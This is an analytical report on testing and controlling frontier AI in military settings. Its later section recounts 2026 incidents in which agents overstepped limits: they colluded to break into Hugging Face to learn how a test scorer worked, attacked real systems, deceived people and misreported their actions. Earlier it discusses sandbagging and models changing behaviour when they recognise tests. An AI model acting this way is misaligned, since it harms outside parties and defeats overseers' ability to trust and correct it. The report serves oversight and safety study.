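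How often models mention a test unprompted depends heavily on the test. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in roughly similar real coding sessions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 57 to 84 percent of the trials and in 5 to 24 percent of the real sessions. By contrast, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found rates below 5 percent in every condition for 11 of 15 models. Low rates are only partly reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5, one of its strongest models of 2026, can do this. For an earlier version, Mythos Preview, researchers examined internal activity as well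 as written reasoning and found signs in about 29 percent of transcripts that the model suspected a test, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the company's findings.

#### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model's ability to recognise a test undermines the evidence only if the model then acts differently, and results on whether it does conflict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which statements about being in a test had little effect on what reasoning models did. Anthropic found only modest effects in Opus 4.8. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 7 percent of runs with the line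 and 34 percent without it. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 53 and 57 percent. Peralice calls the work tentative, and the comparison used a single task, but a drop as large as Fable 5.2's would badly mislead a tester.

The OpenAI models showed the opposite pattern, heeding warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in the test than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen think the models were guessing what the test was for. Models succeeded 61 percent of the time when they correctly inferred that they should respect warnings, but 23 percent of the time when they decided that the test was about resisting malicious instructions and that they should therefore distrust the warning. These numbers are rough, because the comparison covered only six models and the tests approximately matched real sessions. They do suggest that testers can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that real behaviour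 is worse.

The rule of three can give a much weaker bound when a model recognises tests. Suppose a model recognises 80 percent of its trials as tests and never misbehaves in those. Three million clean trials then contain only 600,000 informative ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from one in a million to five in a million. Even the unrecognised trials may be uninformative, because they may give the model no reason to misbehave. If the model recognises every trial that matters, the clean record supports no bound at all. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned testing so often.

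A model's ability to recognise tests mainly weakens evidence about misalignment. A model that can't distinguish a bus from a missile launcher will fail whether or not it recognises the test, so accuracy trials keep most of their value. The exception is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic treats sandbagging as a reason for caution about tests of dangerous abilities.

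In military use, a model can also make the opposite mistake and take a real crisis for a test. The OpenAI models mistook some of their ordinary coding sessions for tests, and a sudden request for nuclear options looks much more artificial than a coding task. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences. CNAS says researchers have done little work on how military settings affect misbehaviour, so the size of this risk is unknown.

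### What other methods can establish

Testing is still useful, and testers have several ways to learn more from a limited number of trials, though each supports a different kind of claim.

#### Asking for less

The simplest approach is to demand less of the software. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear regulators told plant designers never to assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can support that figure with 30,000 trials without a failure, and the designers must then use separate equipment to provide the rest of the safety. Ashmore (2014), who worked at the British defence laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

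Narrow conditions help in the same way. A system that only detects ships, in daylight, through one type of sensor, takes a far smaller range of inputs than a general chatbot. Its bound holds only under those conditions, so something has to stop officers from using it outside them. A second program added as a check may not fail independently of the first, which would make it less useful. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million inputs through 27 versions of one program. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some inputs are hard for everybody.

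#### Simulation and deliberate search

Simulation can run millions of trials. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that fast, cheap computers have eased the shortage of trials they described in 1993. The doubt is then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is right. A simulated enemy uses only the tricks its designers thought of. OpenAI says frontier models can also recognise a simulation by noticing synthetic data and inconsistent replies from simulated tools. CNAS wants the government to build test environments that closely copy military systems, and Congress has already ordered the department to create a standard framework for assessing models. Anthropic now seeds some test scenarios with transcripts of real internal work. Test environments may need constant updating, because OpenAI finds that one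 generation of models can recognise an environment that seemed real to the previous one.

Red teams search for failures deliberately, which exposes rare faults in far fewer trials than random testing. In the truck example, random testing needs about 60,000 trials for a 95 percent chance of exposing the fault, while a tester who thinks to separate the trucks from the launchers needs five. Companies now also use AI to find failures. OpenAI gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power, and these agents have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records.

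A red team can prove that a failure exists, and engineers can then work on it. To estimate the failure rate, they also need to know how often the triggering conditions will arise, which in war is determined by the enemy. If the red team finds nothing, testers learn how hard the system is for that team to break with the time and access it had. This is useful if the team is at least as capable as the enemy.

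#### Forecasting from near misses

Researchers use statistical forecasting to try to predict failures that no trial has produced. Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed one method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer 9,999 times and a dangerous one once. Jones and his colleagues estimate the probability of a dangerous answer to each test prompt, then use the distribution of the highest estimates to extrapolate to a larger number of prompts.

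In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 test prompts have at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, ten have at least a one-in-100,000 chance, and one has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. Prompts become ten times rarer with each tenfold rise in that chance. If the pattern continues, ten million prompts will include about one with at least a one-in-ten chance of a dangerous answer. A tester who ran each of the 10,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no dangerous answers.

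Jones and colleagues reported successful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. This improves on the rule of three, which uses only passes and failures. But the later prompts must come from the same source as the test prompts, and in war an enemy will make sure they don't. The testers must also be able to define the dangerous answer beforehand, so the method can forecast how often a model will recommend a strike without being asked for one, but not a kind of failure that nobody has described.

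#### Fielding in stages

An armed force can also gather evidence by introducing the system in stages, which limits the harm a failure could do. It might first run the system alongside its staff with nobody acting on the output. At 1,000 cases a day, a month without a serious error would bound the rate of such errors at one in 10,000. Commanders could then let one headquarters rely on the system, and later several. The cases are real, which avoids many problems with simulators and leaves a model fewer clues that it is being tested. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) allow for such a start, with looser requirements early in a system's life, but say the decision then depends on how much risk society will accept and is not purely technical. However, if the software fails only when satellites are blinded and the enemy is sending false signals, ten years of peacetime use may not reveal the problem.

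#### Accrediting one task

Many of these methods require testers to know what the system is for. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery argues that the department should accredit a model for a specific use and never declare it safe for government in general. He would let a general model organise the work but give each critical step to a narrow tool that testers have checked for that step. Specifying the use makes the range of inputs and the definition of failure much clearer, but the general model can still attempt everything it could before. An accreditation for summarising cargo documents would not cover a judgment that the cargo was for nuclear weapons, but an analyst could ask the same chatbot for both within a minute.

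The AI Now Institute agrees that nobody can evaluate these systems in the abstract. It sees no evidence that military AI meets safety engineering standards, and goes further by supporting a moratorium until such evidence exists.

One reply is that human staffs have never passed such a test either. At least two states have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and there has been no accidental nuclear war. If each of those 77 years counts as an independent trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 4 percent on the yearly probability of such a war, so the record doesn't rule out a substantial risk. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that surgeons err often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. The comparison supports using AI for tasks in which both people and software make frequent, measurable errors. For decisions involving nuclear weapons, testers can't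 measure either failure rate, so the comparison gives no reason to expect that replacing people would help.

### The strongest claim a tester can make

A careful tester of a frontier model in a military role could defend a statement like this: "This version of the model, with these instructions and data feeds, ranked vehicle sightings from one type of drone in a stated region. It made no serious error in 30,000 cases that the testers drew independently from recent operations and checked against separate evidence. With 95 percent confidence, its rate of serious error on such cases is below one in 10,000. A red team with full access spent three months trying to deceive it, found four ways to do so, and could not repeat them after the operators added checks."

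The tester would have to add that the new checks were in place before the 30,000 trials, or run the trials again. If the model can act as an agent, the tester would also have to report how often the model seemed to recognise the trials as tests. The bound does not cover a deception that the red team missed, another region or a later version of the model, and the tester cannot convert it into a probability of war.

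No armed force has published evidence even this strong for a frontier model. But at 1,000 uses a day, an error rate just under one in 10,000 would still allow a serious error about every ten days. A commander who accepts that rate needs people and equipment that can catch errors that often.

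## What it means to control a deployed system

An armed force that accepts a small error rate in an AI system relies on people to catch the errors. They can do this only if they control the system, which means being able to direct it, see what it does, stop it and repair the consequences in time. The usual safeguard is to have a person approve each action, but this can give much less control than it appears to.

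### The control loop

Engineers describe control as a loop. A controller has a goal, a model of how the process behaves, a way to act on that process, and feedback that arrives in time to correct mistakes. In a household thermostat, these are the target temperature, the assumption that heating warms the room, the heater switch, and the thermometer. If the thermometer sticks at a reading below the target, the room will overheat even though the heater works.

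Nancy Leveson, who tested the 27 program versions with John Knight, built a method of accident analysis on this idea. In her view, a system is safe when it is kept within set limits, and an accident happens when nobody enforces those limits, whether or not any part has broken. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses her method to list ways advanced AI could defeat each part of the loop. Most of these ways apply to a commander who uses 20 AI-guided drones to watch a border and attack missile launchers that cross it.

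The commander's goal has to include the right limits. A rule against flying over the border, for example, does not stop a drone from firing across it. An organisation may also drop good rules after a period without incidents because it concludes that it never needed them. Or a commander may know that the drones should be grounded but keep them flying because the troops have come to depend on them.

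A sensible order can have a bad result if the commander misunderstands the drones. If the drones have learned to hunt support trucks, as in the earlier example, an order to attack launchers will send them after trucks. A commander who overrates the drones will give them tasks they can't do, and one who underrates them will rely on safeguards meant for weaker machines. Even an accurate understanding can suddenly become wrong if a software update changes how the drones behave.

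The means of acting fails if an order to return does not reach the drones or does not change what they do. Jamming is the ordinary cause. Barrett and colleagues add a more speculative cause, in which an AI system with its own goals manipulates the check on who is giving orders and treats the real commander as an impostor.

Feedback can be false, missing or late. The drones might report a destroyed truck as a destroyed launcher. A former senior Israeli officer said reports to the army's leaders did not show whether findings came from analysts or AI, which made the findings hard to evaluate, according to the NZ Herald. The commanders who planned to board the Chinese ship had the same problem. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn of sycophancy, a tendency of models to give users the answers they want, such as a low estimate of civilian harm.

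A correct order can also arrive too late or lapse too soon. If a drone attacks within two seconds and its video takes three seconds to reach the commander, the commander can't react in time and has to predict the attack. Barrett and colleagues expect people to be poor at predicting what fast, complex AI systems will do.

Control often weakens for years before anything goes wrong. Staff stop running a check, their understanding of the system goes out of date, and analysts who always defer to the software lose the skill to assess a target without it. Then one unusual event exposes these weaknesses at once. Leveson advises investigators to ask why the organisation let its controls weaken, since fixing only the final trigger leaves the other weaknesses in place.

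Barrett and colleagues tested their list on only one hypothetical case, an intelligence agency whose AI agents search chat messages for bomb threats, so its practical value is still uncertain. They also assumed that a human is the controller and that the AI is part of the process being controlled. This assumption fits an armed drone or a cyber agent, but in a decision-support system the AI supplies feedback to the commander and shapes the commander's picture of the battlefield. They left that arrangement for later work. Such a system can cause a loss of control even if it follows every order, because the commander bases those orders on its reports.

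### Reliability, alignment and legal authority

A reliable system does the same thing every time, but its operators may still be unable to control it. A naval mine may explode whenever a large enough ship passes, including a hospital ship, and the sailors who laid it can't redirect it. A remotely piloted drone with a faulty motor is unreliable, but its pilot controls it if the pilot can see each fault and land safely.

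Alignment is also separate from control. A munition that loses its radio link and then hits the launcher its commander wanted to hit is aligned with the commander's aims but out of the commander's control. Barrett and colleagues discuss an AI system that disobeys an order because obeying would cause harm that the person giving it has not foreseen. The result may be good, but people at headquarters could not easily tell this refusal from a malfunction. Conversely, operators may keep control of a misaligned model if it can only write suggestions on an isolated computer and a skilled reader checks every one.

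Legal authority over a system is the right to give orders, but it does not guarantee that the system will act as ordered. In April 2003, a Patriot commander had full authority over a battery that fired when he had only ordered it made ready. A hacker who took over the same battery would have controlled it without any authority. After an accident, a court may hold an officer responsible for a system that the officer had no practical way to stop.

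### Three standards for human control

In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 called for "meaningful human control" over weapons. The phrase became popular with governments and scholars, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven found in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) that nobody had a detailed theory of what it meant. They argue that human presence is not enough, because someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on can take part in an attack without the information or the options to influence it.

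In the philosophy of free will, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people control their actions, even if earlier causes determined them, when the actions come from their own capacity to recognise and respond to reasons. A sleepwalker who breaks a vase lacks this control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their own theory on this idea, which they turn into two conditions for machines.

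The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If a commander wants to spare civilians, the weapon has to behave differently when civilians appear. The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understood what the system could do and their own responsibility for it.

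Neither condition requires anyone to watch the weapon at the moment it fires, so a highly autonomous weapon could in principle meet both. Some scholars, including Peter Asaro, disagree and want an operator to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The meaning of tracking is also disputed. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) tries to remove an ambiguity in how designers apply the framework. A weapon could track the reasons its commander actually has or the reasons the commander ought to have. If the commander ordered a massacre, a weapon that tracked the commander's actual reasons would carry out the order despite the reasons against it.

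American policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and need not include a separate decision about every shot. This flexibility lets the policy cover very different weapons, but it makes a breach hard to identify.

Engineers and officials also classify systems by whether and how a person can intervene. A person is in the loop if the system waits for their approval before acting, on the loop if the system acts unless the person stops it, and out of the loop if nobody can step in before it acts. These labels don't show how much the person knows or how long they have to decide.

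### Four systems under these standards

| System | Person's position | Tracking | Tracing | Where judgment matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in defence gun in automatic mode | On the loop, with seconds to act | Good in open sea, poor near friendly aircraft | Usually clear | Switching to automatic mode |
| Loitering munition | In or on the loop while the radio link works, otherwise out | Limited to what its sensors detect | Clear if the commander knew its limits | Choosing the area, type of target and flight time |
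| Target-ranking system | In the loop | Uncertain, because nobody can read how it ranks | Clear on paper, doubtful in practice | Checking the original evidence |
| Cyber agent | Depends on its permissions | Doubtful where military and civilian networks mix | Difficult, with many steps and contributors | Setting its permissions |

A close-in defence gun protects a ship from missiles that have got past its other defences. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds, so in automatic mode the gun finds, tracks and fires at it without waiting for approval. A sailor can stop the gun but has no time to investigate. The crew makes the important decision earlier, when it judges that the area is clear enough to switch the gun on. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's gun shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target, after an officer gave the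 order to fire too early. Both people aboard the aircraft survived. The ship's crew still has considerable control over such a gun, because its task is narrow, its range is short and it does nothing once it is off.

A loitering munition may fly for hours after launch. Suppose a crew sends one to attack any enemy radar in a valley, and the enemy then moves a radar next to a hospital. A munition that detects only radar signals can't respond to the hospital, so it fails the tracking condition. The attack is still traceable to the commander who chose a three-hour flight knowing about this limit. A government could reasonably call such a flight over empty desert an appropriate use of judgment, but not a flight over a city.

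A target-ranking system looks like the safest of the four by the position test because it always waits for a person. But the reviewer usually learns about the target from the software that proposed it. If the commander who signs the order can't tell why one site ranked above another, the signature makes it easy to find someone to blame, but it doesn't show that the commander understood the system, which the tracing condition requires.

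An officer could approve every command before a cyber agent runs it, but a single operation might involve hundreds of commands, and the text of a command may not show that a hospital also uses the server. Approving only the overall plan saves time, but the officer then does not review most of the individual steps. Narrow permissions can give more control than either kind of approval. An agent with login details that work on one network for one hour has fewer ways to cause harm, even if nobody reads its commands.

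### What experiments show about human approval

A person responsible for approving an AI's recommendations may trust them too much, which is called automation bias, or reject them even when they are better than the person's own judgment, which is called algorithm aversion.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, participants did ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft whose features were partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion presented as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The suggestions were right or wrong at random, and the researchers described some advisers as extensively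 tested and others as still in testing.

Participants changed 23 percent of their answers. After AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people more willing to follow its advice, though the differences are modest. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice, and changing an answer was not always a sign of bias.

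*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the civilians 9.0 percent. When the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of following it and civilians 18.2 percent, after adjustment for differences such as skill in the practice rounds.

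The cadets seemed no better at accepting good advice. They rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials, compared with 45.1 percent for civilians, according to Kahn and colleagues. Both figures are probably too high. The study was supposed to count only trials in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer. But the analysis includes 1,592 easy rounds for the 702 civilians, who would have had only about 1,580 with AI advice of any kind, so it appears to count people who had already answered correctly and had no reason to change their answer.

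Other experiments have found much more deference. Colin Holbrook and colleagues, in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), had participants in a simulated drone mission judge whether images showed enemies or civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decisions, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50. Participants had seen each image only briefly and could not check it again, whereas Kahn and colleagues analysed rounds in which the picture contained enough information to find the right answer. Reviewers who see only the software's summary are more like Holbrook's participants.

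None of these studies tested what people do when software fails to raise an alarm or leaves a target off a list. They also lasted minutes, while a military reviewer may see a system give good answers for months. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more automation bias errors when software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Reviewers' alertness is particularly important for rare failures. Suppose a program errs in one case in ten and alert reviewers catch 90 percent of its errors, so one case in 100 goes wrong. A better program errs in one case in 1,000, but its reviewers have come to trust it and catch only 10 percent of its errors, so about one case in 1,100 goes wrong. The better program is still much safer, but an armed force that assumed its reviewers were still catching 90 percent of errors would estimate the remaining risk at a ninth of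 its true size.

### The dispute over Israel's Lavender system

The best-known claim about hurried approval concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli army has used in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male (quoted in Longreads, 2024). +972 and Local Call also reported that the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence early in the war.

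The Israeli army, or IDF, rejects this account. It told the Guardian that the system is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack, and that the army uses no AI to identify militants. Its rules require analysts to verify each target independently and assess the expected civilian harm for each strike. The reply describes these rules but doesn't include how long analysts spent on each name or how many names they rejected, which would be the best evidence against the claim.

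Outside opinion is divided. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the account of decisions made in seconds was probably wrong and that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the army's policy deserves more scrutiny than how attentive its reviewers were. The Conversation cites an Israeli intelligence officer who told another outlet that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue would explain the reported checks of under a minute. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four Israeli digital tools and concluded that they may be increasing the danger to civilians.

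The 20-second figure describes one officer's practice and can't be taken as the army's average. Records of when reviewers opened and closed each file could establish that average, but the army has not published any.

Ynetnews reports that the army approved extensive use of Lavender after the intelligence unit checked a random sample and found the system 90 percent accurate. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people would be on the list by mistake. Checking only that a target is male would remove the wrongly listed women but leave nearly all the wrongly listed men. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that Lavender's output could be a useful starting point, rather like a specialised search engine, if the army had enough analysts to investigate each name.

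### How much time each target gets

The average review time per target is the number of reviewers multiplied by the minutes each has available, divided by the number of targets. Suppose a force has 1,000 targets to review in 24 hours, about as many as US forces reportedly struck on the first day of the war with Iran. Twenty reviewers working without breaks would have 28,800 minutes between them, or 28.8 minutes per target. Five reviewers would have 7.2 minutes per target.

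Less favourable assumptions quickly shorten these times.

| Situation | Minutes per review with 20 reviewers | Minutes per review with 5 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets, spread evenly over the day | 28.8 | 7.2 |
| Reviewers reject half, so 2,000 candidates arrive | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| Three reviewers check each of 1,000 targets separately | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| 500 targets arrive within four hours | 9.6 | 2.4 |

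Keeping 20 people on duty around the clock takes 60 people working eight-hour shifts, before allowing for meals or illness. These numbers are hypothetical and do not describe the actual reviews of targets in Iran.

The time needed to check a target also varies. An analyst may confirm in five minutes that an air base is still where it was last month, but need several hours to establish who lives in an apartment. If a proper check takes 30 minutes on average, 20 reviewers on duty around the clock can complete 960 a day, and five can complete 240. If there are more targets than that, the force has to delay some of them, find more reviewers or accept shallower checks.

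To control a deployed targeting system, a human reviewer needs enough time, evidence separate from the software's summary, the knowledge to interpret that evidence, and the power to reject a target without being punished for slowing the operation. A reviewer who has half an hour but can see only the summary may not learn that the original photograph shows a bus depot.

### Training, interface design and sampling checks

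Defenders of human review reply that these problems have practical remedies. By late 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a declaration that calls for training to reduce automation bias in military AI. The West Point results are encouraging because cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians. Cadets also considered evidence about the adviser, changing their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described it as extensively tested.

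Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training caused the difference. Cadets are a selected group, and they got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. A convincing test would randomly assign officers to training and then check them months later, under pressure and with realistic systems. Training also can't help much if an army's procedures require staff to accept the software's answer.

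Interface designers can make independent checking easier by putting the original image and intercept next to the recommendation and by showing when two apparent confirmations come from the same source. They can also have the reviewer record a judgment before seeing the software's recommendation. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Ujué Agudo and colleagues found that wrong AI advice did more damage when people saw it before making their own judgment. Adding explanations does not always help, and Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplistic or mentally demanding ones can increase misplaced trust.

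In a sampling check, a separate team investigates a random selection of targets in depth before any strike. Commanders learn from the results how often the software and the ordinary reviewers are wrong, which they would otherwise not know. Trainers can also add known false targets to exercises and count how many the reviewers catch.

Sampling catches common errors but can easily miss rare ones. If 10 percent of 1,000 targets are wrong, a random sample of 50 will include at least one of them more than 99 percent of the time. If only one target is wrong, the sample has a 5 percent chance of including it. Sampling therefore can't replace individual review when one mistaken strike could start a war. It can also be used to justify wider use of an error-prone system, as reportedly happened with Lavender after a sample found that one name in ten was wrong.

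All these remedies take time. Suppose checking each target in a sample of 50 takes two hours, or 100 hours in total. Twenty reviewers have 480 hours in a day between them, which would leave 24 minutes for each of the other 950 targets. Five reviewers have 120 hours, which would leave about 76 seconds for each.

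## Whether frontier systems stay within their instructions

A reviewer with 76 seconds for each target has to trust that the software did what its operators asked and nothing else. In 2026, AI companies disclosed a series of cases in which agents went well beyond their instructions and even broke into other organisations' computers.

Researchers call the worst form of this problem loss of control, but they disagree about where it begins. A United Nations scientific panel uses the term when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Barrett and colleagues quote a stricter definition from the International AI Safety Report, which requires that a system operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain control. The worst incidents of 2026 arguably met the UN panel's definition for a few days,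 but none met the stricter one because the operators could still shut the models down.

### The argument for loss of control

1. Training does not fix exactly what a model will pursue or which limits it will respect.
2. A capable model can work towards the wrong result over many steps and get round obstacles on the way.
3. Oversight becomes harder as models become more capable.
4. Some deployments let a model do things that nobody can undo.
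5. A deployed system may therefore do irreversible harm before its operators notice or can stop it.

The argument requires only that a model break a rule to finish its assigned task, not that it be hostile or have a secret plan. The premises don't show how likely such harm is, which depends on how often they all hold at once in real use.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The models had fewer safeguards than its products have. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, but hundreds of them worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

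OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to training runs in May, when agents began leaving each other messages on an internal server and found ways to access the internet. One team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who handled the later security response did not understand its significance. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again.

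Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took a limited amount of private data. Other agents then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests. The next day, OpenAI connected the activity to the intrusion at Hugging Face, which Hugging Face had already made public. OpenAI isolated the main model involved and delayed its largest training runs.

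Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days investigating at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they found about 1,200 agents had used the message board in one week and 700 had joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, and roughly 5 percent came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators examined only that week, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how well its safeguards worked.

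The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Most had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but their messages show they were worried that the automatic scorer would check their method. Many attacked Hugging Face to find out how the scorer worked. It did not check their method, so the attack could not improve their scores. Impossible or nearly impossible tasks seem to have contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

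Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. One paused because, according to its written reasoning, it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated the message as authorisation and continued, although no human had authorised anything.

### Breaches in other tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. The runs affected three organisations, and the earliest took place in April. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the models connected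 to the internet.

The three models involved behaved differently. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and in all four runs it continued after recognising that the systems were real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It reasoned early in the run that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. An unreleased research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it recognised that the target was real. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed.

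There were six breaches in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate reflects the tests as much as the models, because four of the six came from one badly chosen scenario.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of its first alert and found no evidence of real-world harm.

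AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving real people, and an error in some instructions made the task seem impossible by permitted means. But agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had the information to solve the task properly.

AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The model completed an unsanctioned attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did so in a smaller set of runs. GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked even after the testers said that anything not on a list of permitted targets was off limits. OpenAI's standard safeguards were again off, and the model may have recognised that it was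 in a simulation.

A case from October apparently involved Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The research company Trajectory Labs gave about 40 agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to give up, according to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, which relays a BleepingComputer report. The agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents returned to the real one. Epoch AI could not confirm which model was involved.

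### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and later disclosures

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run that was meant to be offline reached a public chatbot. A monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

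Eight days later, news outlets reported that OpenAI had shelved a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes went ahead without permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe and misreported what it had done. It had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and Mint describes a trade-off between that persistence and staying within authorised limits. OpenAI found the problem before customers got the model. It still plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model after investigating the cause, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

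On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had filed a false murder tip with Philadelphia police and submitted a federal form against instructions, according to *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026). On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written but never run scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the behaviour came from training models to resist malicious instructions.

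Counts of such incidents vary widely. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded an average of 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, or about 340 in total. Manifold Security, which sells protection against rogue agents, lists 59 for the period from July 2025 to September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The two organisations are evidently counting different things, and calculating a failure rate from either count would require knowing how many times people used agents. Manifold's list is probably also incomplete for recent months, because the companies on it took a median of 70 days to disclose an incident.

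### How well the premises hold up

#### Training and limits

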